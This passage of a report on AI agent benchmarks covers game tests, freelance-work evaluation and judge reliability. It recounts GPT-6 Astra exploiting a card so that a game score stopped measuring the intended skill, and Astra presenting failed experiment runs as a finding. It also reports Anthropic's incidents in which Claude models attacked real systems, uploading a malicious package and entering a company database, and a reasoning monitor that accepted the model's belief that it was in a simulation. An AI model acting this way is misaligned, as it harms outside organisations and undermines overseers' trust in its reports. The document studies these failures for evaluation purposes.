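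By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The test can no longer separate the best models from each other, but it still separates them from many others, such as Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. The page gives one score per model without stating the harness, and for GPT-6 it uses the higher score.

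### A grid game with adjustable uncertainty

ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, and nothing in them changes between turns. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a game with settings for several kinds of uncertainty. The agent has to collect three keys on a square grid and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 by 5 block of cells around it, which is at most 69% of a 6 by 6 grid and 25% of a 10 by 10 grid.

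Some cells stay unresolved until the agent spends energy to measure them. "Rule tiles" have an undisclosed effect when the agent interacts with them, such as producing a key or a hazard. In the main experiment, up to 20% of the visible cells could be misread, up to 10% of moves could fail, hazards could spread, and the game moved the agent elsewhere every 50 steps. None of this affected the verifier, which checked only whether the agent left through the door with three keys.

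Each model played 50 games at each size. The table shows the share it won.

| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Without Qwen3, the average falls from 45% on the smallest grid to 33% and then 31.5% as the grid grows. Larger grids hide more, but they also require longer walks and leave more time for things to go wrong, so the drop isn't due only to observability. The researchers also stress that the ranking of the models changes with grid size. But with 50 games, each figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points either way, so chance could explain most of those changes.

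They then switched off the other complications and varied one at a time. Moderate noise seemed to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the software moved it every ten steps. GPT-5 mini did best with the most unresolved cells, perhaps because it then measured more often. The researchers suggest that disruption can act as free exploration. This is possible, but each point in these experiments rests on five games, which is too few to show that noise or sudden moves help. A model that wins half its games in the long run will win at least four out of five about 19% of the time, and at most one out of five just as often.

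An exact verifier also doesn't guarantee that a game can be won. By default, the map contains only two keys, so the agent must get the third from a rule tile or an unresolved cell. Each of the two rule tiles produces a key half the time if the agent has enough energy. If a failed tile becomes an empty cell, as the paper's description suggests, both tiles fail in a quarter of games, and the agent then needs a key from an unresolved cell. A perfect player might therefore score well below 100%. In Zhu and colleagues' terms for benchmarks, the game has outcome validity but may lack some task validity.

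### Pokémon, Earthborne Rangers and learning from practice

Pokémon is a popular demonstration because it takes many hours and the agent has to remember where it has been. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt as it plays. The model started with no stored memories or hand-made tools and reached early-to-middle milestones in Pokémon Red and Emerald. But guides to these games are widely available online, so a model may know the route before it starts.

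Epoch AI chose a more obscure game, Earthborne Rangers, to test whether agents improve with practice. It is a board game, played mostly with cards, about exploring a wilderness. An agent plays the first five in-game days ten times, taking notes, and only the better of its last two attempts counts. The software checks 21 objectives that the agent must discover for itself.

At first, models did not improve with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that their scores stayed flat over as many as 30 attempts, far below an expert's 20 out of 21. In the game, "fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Random play led to 3.5 fatigue a round, compared with 2.1 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.6 for the expert.

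Newer models do learn from repeated attempts. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten attempts than with two, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page. Other leading models gained two or three. The harness again affected the scores. Compacting GPT-5.5's conversation at 250,000 tokens, instead of when its context window was nearly full, raised its score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points.

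GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, achieved all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card. The best human player had used the card too, and Epoch AI considers this a legitimate way to play. But the card let a player skip much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the test was meant to measure. The count of objectives was correct but, like the boat's score in CoastRunners, no longer measured what the researchers wanted. Epoch AI banned the card later in September and did not have to write a new grader.

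### Do game scores predict web and computer work?

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that its games make the same demands as real-world tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. If so, models that do better at the games should also do better at work on a computer. There is little direct evidence on this, and the best comes from companies' results tables. The one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for example, includes three models tested on both the games and computer work.

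| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline subset, partial score) | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 90.4% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 73.7% | 74.1% |

The models rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them vary widely. Astra scores 92 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but only seven points higher on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.6 Sol could do a good deal of computer work despite scoring under 8% on the games, so a low game score is poor evidence that a model will be useless for office work.

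The matching order also depends on the harness and on which benchmarks are compared. Astra's game score comes from a harness that retained its reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol's does not. With retained reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. That is higher than Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, 56% to 37%, but lost on DeepSWE, 68% to 72%.

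Epoch AI's general capability index does not settle the question either. Its 59 tests include Earthborne Rangers, chess puzzles and SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page. Combining games and work into one number rests on the assumption that they have something in common. Measuring how much would require running a few dozen models on both, with the same memory settings.

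## Real work and real systems, where nothing resets, 2025–2026

Nobody can reset a customer's bank account or a colleague's inbox and let the agent try again, as an experimenter can with a game, a copied website or a virtual machine.

Suppose the agent from the kettle example pays a $10,000 invoice and again sees a blank page. If the chance that the payment went through is still 18%, paying again creates an expected overpayment of up to $1,800, depending on whether the supplier returns the money. In a test, an agent that makes the same mistake fails one task, and the reset removes the second payment.

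An agent's ability is also harder to measure without a reset, because a second attempt starts from whatever the first one left behind. Some results arrive late. If the job is to bring a website more visitors from search engines, it may take months to see how well the agent did.

Side effects are also harder to detect, because an agent in real use can affect other organisations' systems, which the person checking its work cannot access and has no reason to inspect.

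Developers therefore try to stop harmful actions before they happen. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, and reports that it caused fewer bad outcomes than any other leading model in the comparison. It did even better with OpenAI's usual protections, which include a policy on asking for confirmation. Asking the user takes time, but it is often the only chance to prevent an irreversible action.

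Finally, real work often has no target state that a script could check for. A logo or a floor plan, for example, is finished when the client accepts it.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could produce work that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 freelance projects. They bought most of these from people who had done them on the platform Upwork. The projects range from architecture and product design to audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

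Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files, and its result goes to judges instead of a client. This makes the test repeatable and safe but leaves out much of what makes real work open-ended. The researchers excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear.

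The judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall.

The second and third verdicts count as success, and the majority of three judges decides. The automation rate is the share of successful projects.

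Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed lists of criteria for each project, but found that a result could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. One project asks for a new version of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, delivered as a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. A checklist could confirm the cut, the model and both pictures. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a later update from the Center for AI Safety, describes the ring by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as much better than those of earlier models. The researchers still wouldn't expect a client to accept it, because the prongs holding the stone looked crude.

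Some tests of real work still use written criteria. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, Upwork's study used 322 jobs for which clients had already accepted freelancers' work. Experts wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and sorted them by importance. The criteria make it clearer why a result failed, but the experts have to anticipate possible flaws when they write them.

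### From 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects and the next two on five each, too small a difference to rank them. Manus's six were fairly cheap projects, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all 240. Many of the failures at that time were basic. Corrupted files appeared in 17.6% of the agents' results, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

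The last figure in the table, 41.3%, comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026, and corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in the same comparison. The margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025. For its update, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client might, and the first agent then revised it. The researchers say this improved the results but don't say by how much.

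The professional's work is the standard, so it passes by definition. A second professional might well fail some of the comparisons, just as METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes they reviewed, so 100% is also the wrong benchmark for the 41.3%.

On the Remote Labor Index, the three models in the update did about as well on projects that take people a long time as on short ones, or slightly better, whereas agents on OSWorld 2.0 did worst on the work that takes people longest. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at quick jobs such as writing down the notes of a piece of music.

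### What human judges add and cost

A verdict took 11.4 minutes on average. With three judges for each of 240 projects, that comes to about 137 hours of judging per agent, not counting the time to train the judges.

Using three judges reduces the effect of individual mistakes but does not eliminate it. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. An agent that completed nothing would then score 2.8%, more than Manus did. Because false passes matter a great deal when almost everything fails, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every result that the judges had accepted. The recheck could not catch good work that the judges had wrongly rejected.

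The judges agreed on 94.4% of verdicts, but two judges who each accepted 2.5% of results at random would agree about 95% of the time. The high agreement mostly reflects how rarely the agents succeeded. At an automation rate of 41.3%, random agreement would be only about 52%, so measuring agreement again would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

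A separate test gives better evidence that the judges saw real differences. The judges compared two agents' work side by side and decided which was better or whether the two were equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and two judges preferred opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an agent that opened both results in the appropriate programs. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that the human judges had accepted. They then used it to judge two newer models.

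| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If the automated judge and the human judges both covered all 240 projects, the automated judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's results and the humans accepted 15. At least 28 of the 43 would then be false passes by the human standard. The automated judge matched the humans' overall rate on weak models but was not accurate on better ones, whose failures are harder to spot. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress.

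One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the model in 3D software and look at it, and agents are still bad at operating such software.

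### Epoch AI tests models on its own jobs

Judges on the Remote Labor Index have to imagine a client. Epoch AI avoided this by testing models on work it needs done itself. The first round, in October, included six models and 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research on data centres and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt per task without human help.

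Epoch AI judged the results by the criteria it applies to its employees. The score is the share of these criteria that a result meets, and a task is ready to hand over only at 100% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected every one of these results, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

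The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. For one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A script that checked for a finished experiment and a written conclusion would have passed this work, and someone might have relied on the conclusion before anyone noticed the mistake.

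Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it packed so much information into a chart that the chart was hard to read. A human designer produced a simple one. In general, models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks where they had to infer what was wanted from examples.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with those two models and four others. Again, none met the standard for employees.

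This result is partly due to how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. It removed a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If every task is removed once a model can do it, models will keep failing the test even as they take over more of the job. The results also come from a few tasks at one organisation, so they are better evidence of how agents fail at such work than of how many jobs they could do.

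### Told it was a simulation

The projects and office tasks were real work, but they gave agents little opportunity to do lasting damage. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by one of its partners. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret text from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the environment. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the exercise covered.

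The experimenter normally knows whether an environment is closed, and the agent takes this on trust. Here the experimenters were wrong, and the true answer was part of the hidden state, which an agent could only infer from what it observed.

The belief update from the kettle example applies here too. Suppose the agent starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation, because its instructions say so. It then sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its confidence should fall to about 83%, which would still leave a 17% chance that its next attack hits a real company. A second, independent sign of the same strength should lower its confidence to about 20%.

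In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then entered a real company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic tested whether the evidence had been too weak by showing other copies of Mythos 5 individual observations from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, so the observations did contain the information, and the original model had discounted it while pursuing its task. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

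A false belief therefore does not fully explain the models' behaviour. Several times, when Mythos 5 saw evidence that the internet was real, it reasoned that the action it was planning would succeed either way. Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), when it considered them closer to operational failures. Anthropic now says that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and describes their behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

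Two other models handled the uncertainty differently. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company, but assumed, almost always without question, that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. It had failed to find out whether it had permission, which it could not have learned from the target's website.

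An agent may behave this way even when it knows the internet is real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions but testers had given it internet access on purpose.

The incidents were also hard to detect afterwards. The earliest happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed some of the tests with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further case as serious. No grader for the original exercise would have detected the damage, since it was in other organisations' systems.

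Anthropic then tested several newer automated monitors on the records. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Model judges of web tasks make the same kind of mistake when they accept an agent's claim that it applied a filter.

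Anthropic had not predicted behaviour this serious from its tests before release, so it built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario to test newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because this time they were right, it is hard to predict from the 30% rate what they would do on a system they believed was real.
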